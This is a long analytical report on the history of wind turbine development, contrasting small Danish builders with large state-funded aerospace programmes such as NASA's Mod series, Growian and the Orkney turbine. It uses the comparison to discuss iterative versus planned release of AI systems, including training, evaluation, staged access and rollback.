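# Danish and aerospace-led wind turbine development, and what the contrast suggests for building safe AI

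## What is being compared?

This report compares two efforts to develop wind turbines in the 1970s and 1980s. Governments in the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden paid aircraft, space and heavy engineering firms to design very large turbines. In Denmark, small firms, several of them makers of farm machinery, built much smaller turbines and improved them gradually. Growian, a German state-funded turbine with a rotor 100 metres across, ran for 420 hours before it was dismantled in 1987, while the Danish firm Vestas sold thousands of its 15-metre V15 and later variants. Gipe and Möllerström (2022), in *An overview of the history of wind turbine development*, conclude that today's commercial turbines descend from the small Danish machines rather than the large prototypes.

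Danish turbine builders used incremental development, improving a design in small steps, each based on how the previous version performed in operation. In the rival aerospace-led programmes, large engineering firms with state funding designed big turbines mainly from theory. Developers of artificial intelligence face a choice that looks similar. They can release successive versions of a system and use what they learn from its operation to make later versions safer, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls iterative deployment. Or they can hold a system back until someone has shown, by argument or testing, that it meets a safety standard set in advance, which is planned release. Whether the turbine history is relevant to that choice depends on some engineering details.

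### How a turbine works and how it destroys itself

A turbine blade works like an aircraft wing. Air flowing over it produces lift, and because the blade is bolted to a hub, the lift drives it round in a circle. The blades and hub together are called the rotor. The US Department of Energy's *How a Wind Turbine Works* gives the rotor speed of modern machines as 8 to 20 revolutions a minute. An ordinary generator needs a thousand or more, so a gearbox between the two raises the speed. The generator resists the rotor as it turns the motion into electricity, and this resistance is most of what holds the rotor's speed down.

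The rotor can sit on either side of the tower. An upwind rotor faces the wind and needs a mechanism to keep it pointed that way. A downwind rotor sits behind the tower, where the wind can swing it into line unaided. The wind also pushes its blades away from the tower, so they can be lighter and more flexible. But once per revolution, each blade passes through the sheltered air behind the tower. The load on the blade drops and returns in a fraction of a second, which fatigues the material and makes an audible thump. Engineers argued about this trade-off for decades with little data. In 2024 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory turned the rotor of a 1.5-megawatt research turbine back to front to measure it. *Flipping the Script on Traditional Wind Turbine Technologies* (Plate, 2024) reports that the preliminary results favoured the upwind layout.

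Every turbine also needs a way to shed power in strong wind. Under pitch control, a mechanism turns each blade about its long axis so that it meets the air at a shallower angle and produces less lift. Under stall control, as UL Renewables' *Wind Turbine Power Regulation Method* explains, the blades are typically fixed at one angle and their shape limits the power. Lift increases with the angle between the blade and the oncoming air up to a point. Beyond that point, the air separates from the blade's surface and the lift collapses, which is called stall.

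Fixed blades stall in strong wind because the air meets them at a steeper angle. The wind and the blade tip's own motion combine, so the air reaches the tip at an angle to the plane of rotation whose tangent is the wind speed divided by the tip speed. The Andlinger Center's *The Single Wind Turbine* (2019) works through the case where the tip moves six times as fast as the wind, which gives an angle of about 10 degrees. If the wind doubles while the rotor keeps its speed, the angle grows to about 18 degrees. The blade then stalls and the power levels off, without any moving part to adjust the blade.

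All of this assumes that the generator keeps the rotor at a steady speed. If the connection to the grid fails in a gale, the generator stops resisting and the rotor accelerates. As the blades move faster, the angle shrinks again, the stall disappears, and full lift returns with nothing to slow the rotor. Engineers call it overspeed when a rotor turns faster than it can safely bear. The force pulling each blade outward grows with the square of the rotation speed, so at twice the intended speed the hub must withstand four times the pull. In September 1978 a turbine at Herborg in Denmark went into overspeed this way and, according to the Danish wind-history site Winds of Change, all three blades flew off.

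For turbines that haven't been destroyed, the usual measure of reliability is availability, the share of time a turbine is able to run. According to Gipe and Möllerström, commercial turbines need an availability of more than 98%, which allows about a week of outage a year. One of the large American prototypes of the 1980s had an availability of 37%.

### What engineers had to go on in 1973

Three earlier machines mattered most when governments turned back to wind. The largest was the Smith-Putnam turbine, which began feeding the grid from a Vermont hilltop in 1941. It had two hinged blades downwind of the tower, a rotor 53 metres across and a rating of 1,000 kilowatts. Its builders had no previous experience of wind energy. A bearing failed in 1943, and wartime shortages kept the machine idle for two years. Gipe and Möllerström recount that engineers found during this time that the blade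 spars were too weak for their loads, and welded on reinforcing plates. Cracks soon appeared at the welds. The team kept the turbine running, hoping to finish the tests, and in March 1945 a weld gave way and the machine threw a blade. In *Wind Turbines*, Anderson counts about 1,100 hours of operation in all. The measurements had pointed to the failure, but nobody built a second machine that could use them.

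Johannes Juul, a Danish utility engineer with little formal education, instead began by testing blade shapes in a wind tunnel he built himself. He then put up a small two-bladed prototype with its rotor downwind. The choppy air behind the mast broke several blades, according to How We Get To Next's *A Brief History of Wind Turbines*, and Juul moved the rotor upwind. He later switched to three blades, which he could brace against one another. A 13-metre machine at Bogø followed in 1952 and once ran unattended for nine months. His 24-metre, 200-kilowatt turbine at Gedser entered service in 1957. It used stall control, and to prevent overspeed, the outer part of each blade could turn out of line and act as a brake. The turbine worked regularly until 1967, though its electricity cost more than power from coal or oil.

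Ulrich Hütter, an Austrian designer of sailplanes, wanted his turbines to be light and fast. His 34-metre experimental turbine of 1957 had two slender fibreglass blades downwind of the tower, on a hub that could rock like a see-saw. Its blade tips moved at 9.3 times the wind speed, compared with 4.4 times at Gedser. Hütter's turbine ran intermittently and threw a blade in 1961. But an earlier, smaller design of his sold between 150 and 200 units, and his method of anchoring fibreglass blades, by wrapping the strands around the bolt holes of a steel flange, later became standard on Danish turbines.

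Gipe and Möllerström argue that engineers knew the key features of a good turbine by the mid-1950s. They seem right that the knowledge existed, but a little too reliant on hindsight. In 1973 the Gedser turbine stood idle with a broken drive chain, and the electricity it had produced was expensive. A reasonable engineer could have thought that Hütter's fibreglass blades were the future.

The oil embargo of 1973 made governments want this small body of experience, as the price of oil trebled in little over a year. Gipe and Möllerström describe two camps, often hostile to each other. One wanted a central programme on the model of the atomic bomb project, in which officials would choose the designs, the contractors and the electricity companies that would host the machines. The other, a mixture of activists and entrepreneurs, distrusted that establishment and thought that small and medium-sized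 companies should develop turbines incrementally. Gipe and Möllerström plainly side with the second camp and call the aerospace effort an "abject failure", whereas Anderson allows that the big prototypes were valuable research tools. The camps did not follow national borders, since Denmark had a state programme of its own, with two 630-kilowatt turbines at Nibe, and the United States had plenty of backyard builders.

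### How developers make and release an AI model

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed series of arithmetic steps. These steps combine the user's text with the weights to produce a probability for each possible next word (strictly, for each fragment of a word). The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. Training corrects them. A program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, hides the next word and scores the model's prediction. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right word, so it is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when the probability is near zero. The program then calculates which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the penalty, and shifts each weight slightly that way. It repeats this process across the whole collection.

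In a further phase of training, developers use similar adjustments to reward answers that human raters or other models prefer, or solutions that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. They may also write long descriptions of the conduct they want. These descriptions are training material rather than blueprints, and developers have to test the finished model to find out how closely it follows them.

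A model's behaviour is learned rather than specified part by part. A turbine engineer who finds a blade root cracking can change the drawing to specify a thicker flange, but a developer whose model gives dangerous medical advice has no equivalent drawing to change. Researchers can partly trace some behaviours to patterns inside a model, and extra training that removes one fault may disrupt other behaviour.

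Before release, developers test a model's abilities and behaviour in pre-deployment evaluations. These include banks of questions, deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, and trial tasks in which the model operates a computer. The tests only sample the model's behaviour, and users will create situations that no tester tried. Most companies then run the model on their own machines and let customers send requests to it. They may use staged access, giving the model first to a few monitored users and then to more as evidence accumulates. If something goes wrong, they can add a filter, change the model's standing instructions, train it further, or restore an earlier version (a rollback). Some developers instead publish the model's weights (open weights), which lets anyone copy and run the model, but nobody can recall the copies.

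### The terms of the comparison

The turbine side of the comparison includes an inspector, the test station that Denmark set up at the Risø research centre in the late 1970s. According to How We Get To Next, buyers could claim tax credits only for turbines that the station had approved. Turbine owners also shared their experience through an association.

| | Danish wind turbine | AI system |
|---|---|---|
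| Unit | One machine on one site | One model version, serving many users at once |
| Failure | A broken blade, a rotor in overspeed | A harmful answer, a damaging action, help with a crime |
| User | An owner who lives with the machine and belongs to an owners' association | A person or firm that sends requests and rarely sees the system's workings |
| Inspector | The Risø test station | The developer's own testers, outside evaluators, in some places a regulator |
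| Repair | A stronger or better part | A filter, new instructions, further training or a rollback |
| Next version | A somewhat larger turbine of the same kind | A newly trained model, possibly with abilities the last one lacked |

The main question for this table is whether releasing AI systems gradually and learning from their use makes them safer than planning extensively before release. A second question is where the analogy breaks down, especially for failures that cannot be undone. One mismatch is that historians judge turbines by hours run, electricity generated and machines sold, none of which directly measures safety. A turbine that stands still is a commercial failure, but it is safe. The Danish success was primarily one of reliability and cost, so drawing a lesson from it about preventing harm requires further argument.

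### Small steps, learning from use, and light planning

People who cite the Danish case often treat small steps, learning from use and light planning as one thing. Taking small steps means changing little from one version to the next. Anderson calculates that the dimensions of new turbines have grown by about 7% a year since 1975. Learning from use requires a feedback loop in which people use a design, see what fails, find the cause and change the design. Light planning means building with little prior calculation or testing. A programme can have any one of these without the others, and there are examples in the history of wind power.

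NASA built a series of turbines in the 1970s and 1980s, but a series only creates a feedback loop if designers apply what they learned from one version to the next. The blades of NASA's first machine made a troublesome noise as they passed behind the tower. The much larger Mod-1 repeated the fault, and neighbours complained.

Terry Mehrkam, who built turbines in Pennsylvania at about the same time, did little planning and learned too little from accidents. His 12-metre machines had no protection against overspeed. Gipe and Möllerström relate that he had several serious runaways without changing the design, and that he died trying to stop another. Danish builders also started without overspeed protection, but they changed their designs after the first accidents.

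Between 1975 and 1978, teachers, students and volunteers at the Tvind school in western Denmark built a turbine with a 54-metre rotor, then the largest in the world, without working up to it in small steps. They planned it carefully. They took advice from professional engineers, borrowed Hütter's flange design, fitted the blades with parachutes in case the pitch control failed, and cut the machine's rating from 2 megawatts to 1 as a precaution. The turbine was still running in 2021.

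Juul does not fit the popular picture of the Danish tinkerer well. He learned from every machine he built, but he also used a wind tunnel, and each of his turbines swept roughly three times the area of the one before. Incremental development, as defined above, combines small steps with learning from use, and it can include calculation.

The same goes for AI. A company can test a model for months before release and still learn from its users afterwards, or publish a new version every few weeks without ever investigating why the last one failed. Frequent releases are small steps only if each model can do little that the previous one could not, and release dates don't show whether that is the case.

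## Why did the American and British programmes fail?

The American programme was planned to be gradual. NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio managed it from 1973 to 1988, mostly for the US Department of Energy, and its planners expected to need three generations of experimental turbine. Engineers would identify the design problems with the first, apply what they had learned to the second, and make the third reliable and cheap enough to attract private money. *Bibliography of NASA-Related Publications on Wind Turbine Technology 1973-1995* (Spera, 1995) reprints a history of the programme by L. V. Divone. NASA sponsored the volume, so the account is favourable, though it openly reports cracks and breakdowns. The hours in the table come mainly from Spera and from Gipe and Möllerström.

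| Turbine | Builder | Rotor | Rating | First ran | Operating hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-0 | NASA | 38 m | 100 kW | 1975 | Test bed until 1987 |
| Mod-0A (four built) | NASA, then Westinghouse | 38 m | 200 kW | 1977 | 38,000 in all; 13,045 for the one in New Mexico |
| Mod-1 | General Electric | 61 m | 2,000 kW | 1979 | Disputed: none, or about 330 |
| Mod-2 (five built) | Boeing | 91 m | 2,500 kW | 1980 | 16,000 for three in Washington State; 8,658 for the one in California |
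| WTS-4 | Hamilton Standard | 79 m | 4,000 kW | 1982 | 6,700 or 7,200 |
| Mod-5B | Boeing | 98 m | 3,200 kW | 1987 | 20,561 |

### The American machines

NASA's own engineers built the Mod-0 near Sandusky, Ohio. They put two blades downwind of the tower, as on the Smith-Putnam and Hütter turbines, partly because economic studies suggested that a third blade would not pay for itself on a large machine. Each blade had an aluminium skin over ribs and spars, like an aeroplane wing. The lattice tower had a staircase up the middle, which blocked so much wind that the blades took a sharp knock every time they passed behind the tower. Removing the staircase reduced the loads to a tolerable level. NASA then kept the Mod-0 for a decade as a test bed and tried it with an upwind rotor, a single blade, wooden blades and a more flexible tower.

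The Mod-0A was much the same machine with twice the power. NASA and Westinghouse put four of them on small electricity grids in New Mexico, Puerto Rico, Rhode Island and Hawaii. The aluminium blades soon cracked near the root. Each blade was jolted as it passed behind the tower, which happened 2,400 times an hour at 40 revolutions a minute. That amounts to about 30 million jolts per blade over the 13,000 hours that the New Mexico turbine eventually ran. Wood or fibreglass blades replaced the aluminium ones and did much better. The builders also improved details on each new turbine based on the one before, which was the closest the American programme came to incremental development. The fourth turbine, in Hawaii, was the most durable. Thomas (1982), in *DOE/NASA Lewis Large-Wind-Turbine Program*, reports that the last machine installed had an average availability of 80% in its first year.

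General Electric built the Mod-1 on a hill above Boone, North Carolina, with steel blades from Boeing. It had ten times the power of a Mod-0A but the same layout, a rigid two-bladed rotor behind a lattice tower. Its thumping annoyed residents of the valleys below. The Solar Energy Research Institute's study, *Acoustic noise associated with the MOD-1 wind turbine*, traced the noise to the tower's thick cylindrical legs. Pulses of pressure carried into people's houses. Terrain and weather could focus the sound, so the turbine was sometimes a nuisance far away but quiet close up. NASA slowed the rotor from 35 to 23 revolutions a minute, which cut the speed of the blade tips from about 112 metres a second to 73. This solved the noise problem but required a new generator with three-quarters of the old one's power. Then some badly tightened bolts between the shaft and the hub failed. Funds were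 short, and NASA decided to dismantle the machine.

The Mod-1 performed dismally. It seems to have run for only about 330 hours in total, although the local electricity cooperative had it in service for two years. *Experience and Assessment of the DOE/NASA MOD-1 2000 kW Wind Turbine Generator*, by Collins, Shaltens and colleagues, records that it reached its rated power in February 1980. Gipe and Möllerström are therefore a little unfair to credit it with no operating hours and rank it as the worst-performing large turbine ever built.

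Gipe and Möllerström report noise at the Mod-0, while Spera's account mentions only the heavy loads behind the tower. The noise and the loads had the same cause, so NASA had a warning either way. Collins and colleagues date the start of work on the Mod-1 to 1974, a year before the Mod-0 was complete. General Electric's engineers had probably settled on the layout before they could learn from the Mod-0 what was wrong with it.

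For the Mod-2, Boeing moved the rotor upwind to reduce the noise and the repeated loads. As on Hütter's turbine, the hub could rock, which reduces the bending of the shaft when the wind pushes harder on one blade than on the other. Three of the five machines stood together at Goodnoe Hills in Washington State. In June 1981 the safety system on one of them failed and the rotor went into overspeed, causing such serious damage that the three did not run together again until May 1982. Cracks started at mounting holes in the shafts, and leaking grease seals ruined bearings in the movable blade tips. A fourth Mod-2 went to Wyoming. The Californian electricity company PG&E bought the fifth, which is the machine with the 37% availability. It produced 40% of what it could have generated if it had run reliably, and PG&E eventually demolished it with explosives in front of television crews.

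General Electric and Boeing each set out to design an even larger successor, the Mod-5, with a capacity of about 7 megawatts and a rotor more than 120 metres across. Then the government cut the budget. General Electric withdrew, citing poor sales prospects and the expected end of tax credits, and Boeing reduced its design to 3.2 megawatts and 98 metres. The delay probably helped, because Boeing could use what it had learned from the Mod-2s. It had better methods for calculating the loads, and it let the rotor's speed vary with the wind, which reduced the strain and captured more energy.

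The Mod-5B, of which Boeing built only one, was the best machine of the series. It started turning in Hawaii in July 1987, reached 95% availability in its acceptance trial, and in one month of 1991 generated more electricity than any single turbine had before. In its first 55 months of commercial service it ran for 18,920 hours, a little under half the time, though some of the idle hours must have been calm. Gipe and Möllerström put its output after four years at 70% of the revised projection for the site.

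The WTS-4 was separate from the Mod series. Hamilton Standard, an aerospace firm in Connecticut, built it in Wyoming with a Swedish partner for the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that hoped wind power would save water behind its hydroelectric dams. An overspeed incident damaged the drive train, and the bureau stopped running the turbine. A private owner repaired it and ran it until January 1994, when the control system malfunctioned in high winds and a blade hit the tower. It ran for 6,700 hours according to Spera, or 7,200 according to Gipe and Möllerström. Either figure is about 7% of its eleven years on the site.

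### Britain's large turbine and its smaller ones

Britain started later and hesitated for longer. *A history of the UK renewable energy programme, 1974-88* (Wilson, 2012) shows from government files that the Department of Energy's advisers were at first tempted to let the Americans develop the technology and then buy it. In late 1976 they asked for the minimum programme that would keep the department's position "defensible". The following June, the department's technical unit recommended support for commercial turbines of around 100 kilowatts. The department instead paid a group led by the engineering company Hawker Siddeley Dynamics to design a 3.7-megawatt turbine with a 60-metre rotor.

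Wilson argues that officials judged every energy source by whether it could replace power stations, and a 100-kilowatt turbine looked trivial by that standard. They also wanted exports and were watching the American budget grow. By 1979 they had the broader aim of establishing whether turbines were feasible on land and at sea, and how much they could add to the national supply.

The builders were the Wind Energy Group, a consortium of the construction company Taylor Woodrow, British Aerospace (which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley Dynamics) and the electrical firm GEC. The government moved the site from the Scottish mainland to Burgar Hill in Orkney, where the electricity board was burning expensive diesel oil and badly wanted the power. Negotiations then took nearly two years. The group wanted the government to guarantee all its costs and its profit. The two sides signed contracts only in August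 1982, after the government had accepted most of the risk.

*The coming of wind power*, a newspaper report by Hawkes from February 1981, called it "a brave step" to go almost straight to a machine of this size, and noted that the Americans had increased the size of their machines "little by little". David Lindley, who ran the group, was confident. According to the report, Lindley's engineers had already calculated many of the solutions that the Americans had reached by trial and error, such as steel blades.

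Calculation had led the British to a design much like the Mod-2, with two steel blades whose tips could turn. But in early 1981 this similarity was weak evidence for the design. The Mod-2 had hardly run, and the fatigue loads on its rotor later proved higher than its designers had calculated. Steel blades also turned out to be a dead end. The British planned to check their calculations by building a 250-kilowatt turbine with a 20-metre rotor on the same hill. Hawkes expected it to start in the winter of 1981–82, in time to influence the larger design. But the Wind Energy Group refused to go ahead with the smaller turbine until it had its guarantees for the larger one.

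Sources give different ratings and dates for the Orkney turbine because the design changed and the schedule slipped. The early design was rated at 3.7 megawatts, but the turbine as built was rated at 3 megawatts and had a 60-metre rotor. In 1981 the government hoped to have it running by 1983–84. Hansard (1987), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, inaugurated it on 10 November 1987.

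The Orkney machine, which Wilson calls an "elegant white elephant", ran for 4,758 hours in all. Even a more reliable machine would have been hard to sell. The designers had designed it for one of the windiest places in Britain, and it needed a wind of 17 metres a second, close to a gale, to reach full power. Most of the export market had disappeared when American tax credits largely expired at the end of 1985, and buyers could already get smaller Danish turbines.

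The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that supplied England and Wales, ran its own project at Carmarthen Bay in South Wales. It wanted a proven commercial turbine, so it bought a 24-metre, 200-kilowatt American design, built by the Glasgow firm James Howden. The board switched it on in November 1982. Blades of this design had already given trouble in the United States, and they failed again after 400 hours. In May 1983 the board nevertheless announced a 90-metre, 4-megawatt turbine for Richborough in Kent. By November 1987, according to a written answer in Hansard (1987), the Richborough project had shrunk to 55 metres and 1 megawatt.

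Carmarthen Bay also became a test site for vertical-axis turbines, which turn about an upright shaft and can take wind from any direction. Price (2006), in *UK Large-Scale Wind Power Programme From 1970 to 1990*, says that the design of Peter Musgrove, a British wind pioneer, grew out of an undergraduate project at Reading University and for a time seemed able to compete with horizontal-axis turbines. The board tested it alongside three other commercial designs, and later British wind projects used the results. When Musgrove's idea came before the government's wind committee in 1980, the members were wary of paying for a megawatt-sized version of something so new, and recommended a machine of 25 to 30 metres first. This was sensible, but unfortunately they did not apply the same caution to the 60-metre turbine they were backing at the time. Their reason was that other countries were already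 building large horizontal-axis machines, but few of those had run for long.

### Was it the size?

There is good reason to blame the jump in size. The power available to a rotor grows with the square of its diameter, while the weight of a blade that keeps the same proportions grows with the cube. Enlarging a successful design therefore adds weight faster than power and puts more strain on the blades.

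Germany's Growian is the clearest example of too large a jump in size. The research ministry called Ulrich Hütter out of retirement to advise on it, and he suggested an 80-metre rotor driving a generator of only 1 megawatt. According to *Visible winds* (Hesse, 2021), Hütter and Erich Hau, a leading engineer at the contractor MAN, both recommended scaling up gradually from Hütter's 34-metre turbine. The project still went ahead with a 100-metre rotor and a 3-megawatt generator. The planned tower was too tall for the available cranes, so MAN had to seek approval for a shorter one. Growian cost 90 million marks and spent most of its three-year test period under repair.

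The area a rotor sweeps is a rough measure of the jumps in size. Growian swept nearly nine times the area of Hütter's turbine, and the large Orkney machine nine times that of its small neighbour. But the Mod-1 swept only about two and a half times as much as the Mod-0A, and the Mod-2 a little over twice as much as the Mod-1. Juul's steps in Denmark were larger than NASA's. A big increase in rotor size therefore does not by itself distinguish NASA's failures from Juul's success, although the step from the Mod-0A to the Mod-1 was hardly cautious, since the power rating rose tenfold. The turbine at Carmarthen Bay failed despite its small rotor.

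A better explanation for the American case is that the designers started new large turbines without waiting to learn from the previous ones. By contrast, Juul's turbine at Bogø had been running for about five years when his larger one at Gedser entered service. NASA signed the contract for the Mod-2 in August 1977, two years before the Mod-1 delivered any power. General Electric and Boeing started on the Mod-5 in July 1980, four months before the first Mod-2 turned. Engineers did carry some lessons forward, mostly from the Mod-0 test bed, which they rebuilt in 1979 to imitate the Mod-2. But experience with one large machine mostly came too late to inform the design of the next, until budget cuts delayed the Mod-5B. An AI company could lose the same feedback if it trains its next model before it has learned much from the current one.

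### Few machines and special parts

NASA oversaw the construction of only twelve turbines in fifteen years, and several were the only one of their design. With a single machine, it is hard to tell whether a fault comes from a badly tightened bolt or a bad design, and any breakdown stops the experiment. Having even four copies of the Mod-0A helped.

According to Gipe and Möllerström, NASA expected large turbines to be cheaper for the power they produced but found the opposite. Components made for only a few machines were expensive, maintenance crews needed special equipment, and repairs took a long time. The eleven months it took to get all three turbines at Goodnoe Hills running again are consistent with this account. Volunteers at Tvind, by contrast, had built their turbine with existing parts such as a ship's propeller shaft and a gearbox from a Swedish copper mine.

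The two companies that built the WTS-4 also built a turbine of the same basic design at Maglarp in Sweden, rated at 3 megawatts instead of 4. The Swedish turbine ran for 26,159 hours, nearly four times as long as the WTS-4. The lower rating may have helped, but the comparison suggests that much of the poor American result came from how the owners ran and repaired the WTS-4, and perhaps from bad luck, rather than from its design.

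### Did aircraft engineers misunderstand the job?

The aluminium blades of the early machines are the best evidence that the programmes borrowed aircraft methods that did not suit wind turbines. NASA wanted light blades because little was known about how the structure would vibrate, and aircraft construction was the obvious way to make them. But this construction was a poor match for a rigid downwind rotor.

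Boeing made a subtler mistake with the Mod-2. Measurements showed that the rotor would probably need repairs for fatigue cracks after about 10 years, not the predicted 30. Spera blames the simple wind models that engineers used at the time. A gust may cover only part of the circle that the blades sweep, such as the upper left. Even if the gust rises and fades slowly, each blade passes through it once per revolution, so the load on the blade changes rapidly and repeatedly. The models did not represent this adequately, and designers used the Mod-2 measurements to improve them.

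This was a gap in everybody's knowledge in 1977, so it would be harsh to blame aircraft engineers in particular. The evidence that they misjudged maintenance is weaker. The parts that broke on the Mod-2 were often ordinary ones, such as a grease seal, that engineers in any industry could have got wrong.

There is also evidence that aerospace firms could build good turbines when they made them smaller and in greater numbers. In 1984 the Wind Energy Group, with British Aerospace still a partner, put up a prototype of the MS-2, a three-bladed, 25-metre machine. Gipe, in *In the Wake of Wind*, reports that the group installed twenty of them in California in 1986 and that they ran until 2015. Westinghouse, after its work on the Mod-0A, developed a 600-kilowatt upwind turbine and installed fifteen in Hawaii. In 1989 their availability was 80%, well below that of commercial machines but better than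 that of most experimental ones.

### Contractors who did not have to sell

Gipe and Möllerström complain that most of the aerospace contractors were content to move from one government contract to the next. The Wind Energy Group's insistence on a guaranteed profit in Orkney supports their complaint. A firm with a guaranteed profit loses little if the turbine stands idle and has less reason to choose a design that customers would buy.

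Some of Growian's backers may have benefited from its failure. RWE, one of the electricity companies in the project, had invested mostly in coal and nuclear power. Hesse reports that RWE board member Günther Klätte expected Growian to fail and thought this would show opponents of nuclear power that wind could not replace it. She doubts that anyone planned the failure from the start, and the ministry denied it. But a company with this attitude seems unlikely to have fought to keep the machine running.

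Having to sell turbines did not guarantee their quality either. After Carmarthen Bay, Howden designed its own turbine and won an order for 75 of them in California, which it rushed to finish before the tax credits expired. All the blades broke, and the episode cost more than £13 million. Peter Jamieson, who had helped to design the blades, blamed the lack of adequate testing. Westinghouse could not find buyers for more of its turbines and closed its wind business.

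The Wind Energy Group tried hardest to turn its research into a business. It decided that the MS-2 could not compete with Danish machines and replaced it with a two-bladed design, the MS-3. Some MS-3s lost their rotors in a violent storm in Wales in 1993. By 1998 the group had developed six prototypes and sold 80 turbines, too few for the business to survive. Lindley and Andrew Garrad, another of the engineers, later suggested that the group might have done better to keep improving the MS-2.

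### Were they ever meant to be products?

Defenders of the large machines say critics judge them by the wrong standard, because the machines were experiments. Supporters of MAN's later turbines argued that they were only for demonstration and testing, and Parkinson called the Orkney turbine "experimental" when he told Parliament about it. An experiment can succeed even if the apparatus breaks, provided people learn from the breakage.

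By this standard the American programme achieved a good deal. It produced most of the roughly 620 publications in Spera's bibliography, many of them useful for turbines of any size. The Mod-0 tests helped establish laminated wood as a blade material. The trouble at Boone led to methods for predicting noise and television interference before a turbine is built. The Mod-0A on Block Island, Rhode Island, at times supplied more than half of the island's electricity, which showed how intermittent power affects a small grid. At Goodnoe Hills, engineers used kites, balloons and smoke to measure how one turbine disturbs the wind for the next, and designers of commercial wind farms later used the results.

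The defence that these turbines were only experiments is convincing for the Mod-0 and the Mod-0A, but much less so for the Mod-2. Thomas, writing for NASA in 1982, gives the Mod-2's specific objective as a turbine whose hundredth copy would produce electricity for less than 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, which is a commercial goal. The British government also described its wind research in 1987 as a basis for commercial use by the late 1990s. Growian was meant from the beginning to be both a test facility and the prototype of a commercial power plant. If the sponsors had wanted only measurements, they could have got many of them from smaller machines at much lower cost. The large machines were supposed to show that big turbines were nearly ready for electricity companies to buy, and they did not.

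## How did Danish builders learn from turbines in use?

In August 1977 Erik Grove-Nielsen started a firm called Økær Vind Energi in an old farm building in Jutland, the Danish mainland. He had noticed that people who built their own turbines always had trouble with the blades, so he began selling ready-made fibreglass ones. He sold only four sets of his first model. He drove from one blacksmith to the next with a blade sticking out of his Volkswagen, but could not persuade any of them to build turbines. Orders came in 1978, after a local renewable-energy group asked him for a longer, 5-metre blade. By mid-September two turbines with the new blades had destroyed themselves. Grove-Nielsen's response is a good example of a complete feedback loop.

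### A brake for runaway rotors

Grove-Nielsen writes on Winds of Change that he tested every 5-metre blade he made in the first year under a static load, using sandbags. The authorities required only a steel wire running through the blades and joining them at the hub in case they came off. Both precautions dealt with blades that might break or come loose in ordinary use. The builders relied on mechanical brakes to keep a rotor with sound blades from turning too fast, a danger neither precaution addressed.

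The self-builders could have known better, because Juul's turbine was still standing at Gedser with its pivoting blade tips. They copied its layout but left out the tips, an omission Gipe and Möllerström attribute to enthusiasm.

The turbine in the Herborg accident, described earlier, belonged to the machinist Karl Erik Jørgensen and spun out of control on 2 September 1978. On 15 September, the mechanical brakes failed on a turbine at Stoholm in a storm with winds of 25 metres a second. The rotor spun out of control and the whole machine fell from the top of the tower while its owner, the blacksmith Kristian Krogh, was standing inside. Two builders had lost turbines in the same way within a fortnight, so bad luck or bad workmanship was an unlikely explanation, and Grove-Nielsen stopped production.

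Grove-Nielsen's first idea was to put a parachute on each blade, as the builders at Tvind had done. A customer, Henry Jørgensen, talked him out of it and suggested the Gedser tips instead. Jørgensen expected owners to get annoyed when the parachutes came out too often and to cut the wires, which would leave them with no protection. Grove-Nielsen got hold of Juul's 1949 patent drawings, but Juul had used a hydraulic brake, which needs a control system. Grove-Nielsen did not want to rely on self-builders to make one properly, so he used a spring.

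The outer end of the blade was now a separate piece on a shaft, and the spring held it in against the outward pull created by the rotor's rotation. This works as a speed limit because the outward pull grows with the square of the rotation speed. Suppose the tip weighs 5 kilograms and sits 4.5 metres from the hub. At 75 revolutions a minute, the speed for which Grove-Nielsen designed the blade, it pulls outward with about 1,400 newtons, the weight of 140 kilograms. If the rotor turns 10% faster, the pull rises to about 1,700 newtons. A spring that gives way at 1,700 newtons holds the tip in place during normal running and releases it at 10% overspeed.

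Once released, the tip slides outward along a groove in the shaft, which twists it 90 degrees. Its flat side then faces the direction of travel, so it drags against the air instead of producing lift. The drag grows with the square of the speed and acts at the end of the blade, where it has the most leverage on the rotor. The brake needs no electricity and no attention from the owner.

Grove-Nielsen delivered the first blades with tip brakes to Jørgensen at Herborg on 13 November. A few days later, Jørgensen wanted to test them in a wind of 12 to 15 metres a second. Grove-Nielsen would have preferred a calmer day, but Jørgensen said he would otherwise do it alone. With a witness from a technical institute in Aarhus present, they disconnected the generator and disabled the mechanical brake to recreate the September accident. The rotor sped up very fast until the tips came out and slowed it.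 The external springs were noisy, so later sets had them inside the tip.

A working brake was ready about ten weeks after the first accident, partly because the accidents were spectacular and Juul had already solved the problem. Grove-Nielsen built the brake into every new blade, so the correction did not depend on each self-builder's judgement. But he nearly went out of business while production was stopped, because bills kept arriving and the bank refused to lend to him. A private innovation foundation sent him 50,000 kroner, about 8,000 dollars, within a week of hearing about his situation. Without that money, he probably could not have afforded to stop selling blades he knew were dangerous.

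### From 22 to 55 kilowatts

Christian Riisager, a carpenter, was the first of the new Danish builders. He connected a home-made turbine to the electricity grid in 1975. He reportedly asked nobody's permission and ran his meter backwards, though Gipe and Möllerström warn that this story may be apocryphal. In 1976 he built two 22-kilowatt turbines for sale. They looked like small versions of the Gedser machine, with struts and wires bracing three wooden blades, and the first models had no air brakes.

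Andersen and Drejer (2006) write in *Systemic Innovation in a Distributed Network* that Riisager's first machine led to 72 turbines over two years in the mid-1970s. That figure seems too high, since Denmark had only 24 turbines in operation in 1979, about three quarters of them Riisager's. The production figures in Winds of Change's *Danish Turbine makes 1975* add up to a more plausible 28 over his whole career as an independent maker in the 1970s and early 1980s, excluding prototypes and machines other firms built to his design.

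Riisager's design was a dead end because its defects, though tolerable in a small turbine, were obstacles to building a larger one. Small wind-driven wheels, called fantails, kept the rotor facing the wind, so an operator could not turn the machine out of the wind to service it. The braced rotor was also weak if the machine swung round and took the wind from behind. About 200 turbines of this type were running in California in 1985, and some lasted three decades. Their owners' experience would have suggested that the design was sound, which was true only at that size.

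The designs that led to larger machines started at the Tvind school. Alongside their giant turbine, the builders there made an 11-kilowatt one with 4.5-metre blades, and they let other builders borrow the blade moulds, according to Tvindkraft's *A trailblazing windmill*. Grove-Nielsen's first blades came from one of these moulds, which he borrowed and then bought for 2,500 kroner. The blades were not very efficient and were valuable mainly for Hütter's method of attaching them to the hub. Grove-Nielsen kept this joint for his 5-metre blade, which did not need Riisager's struts and wires.

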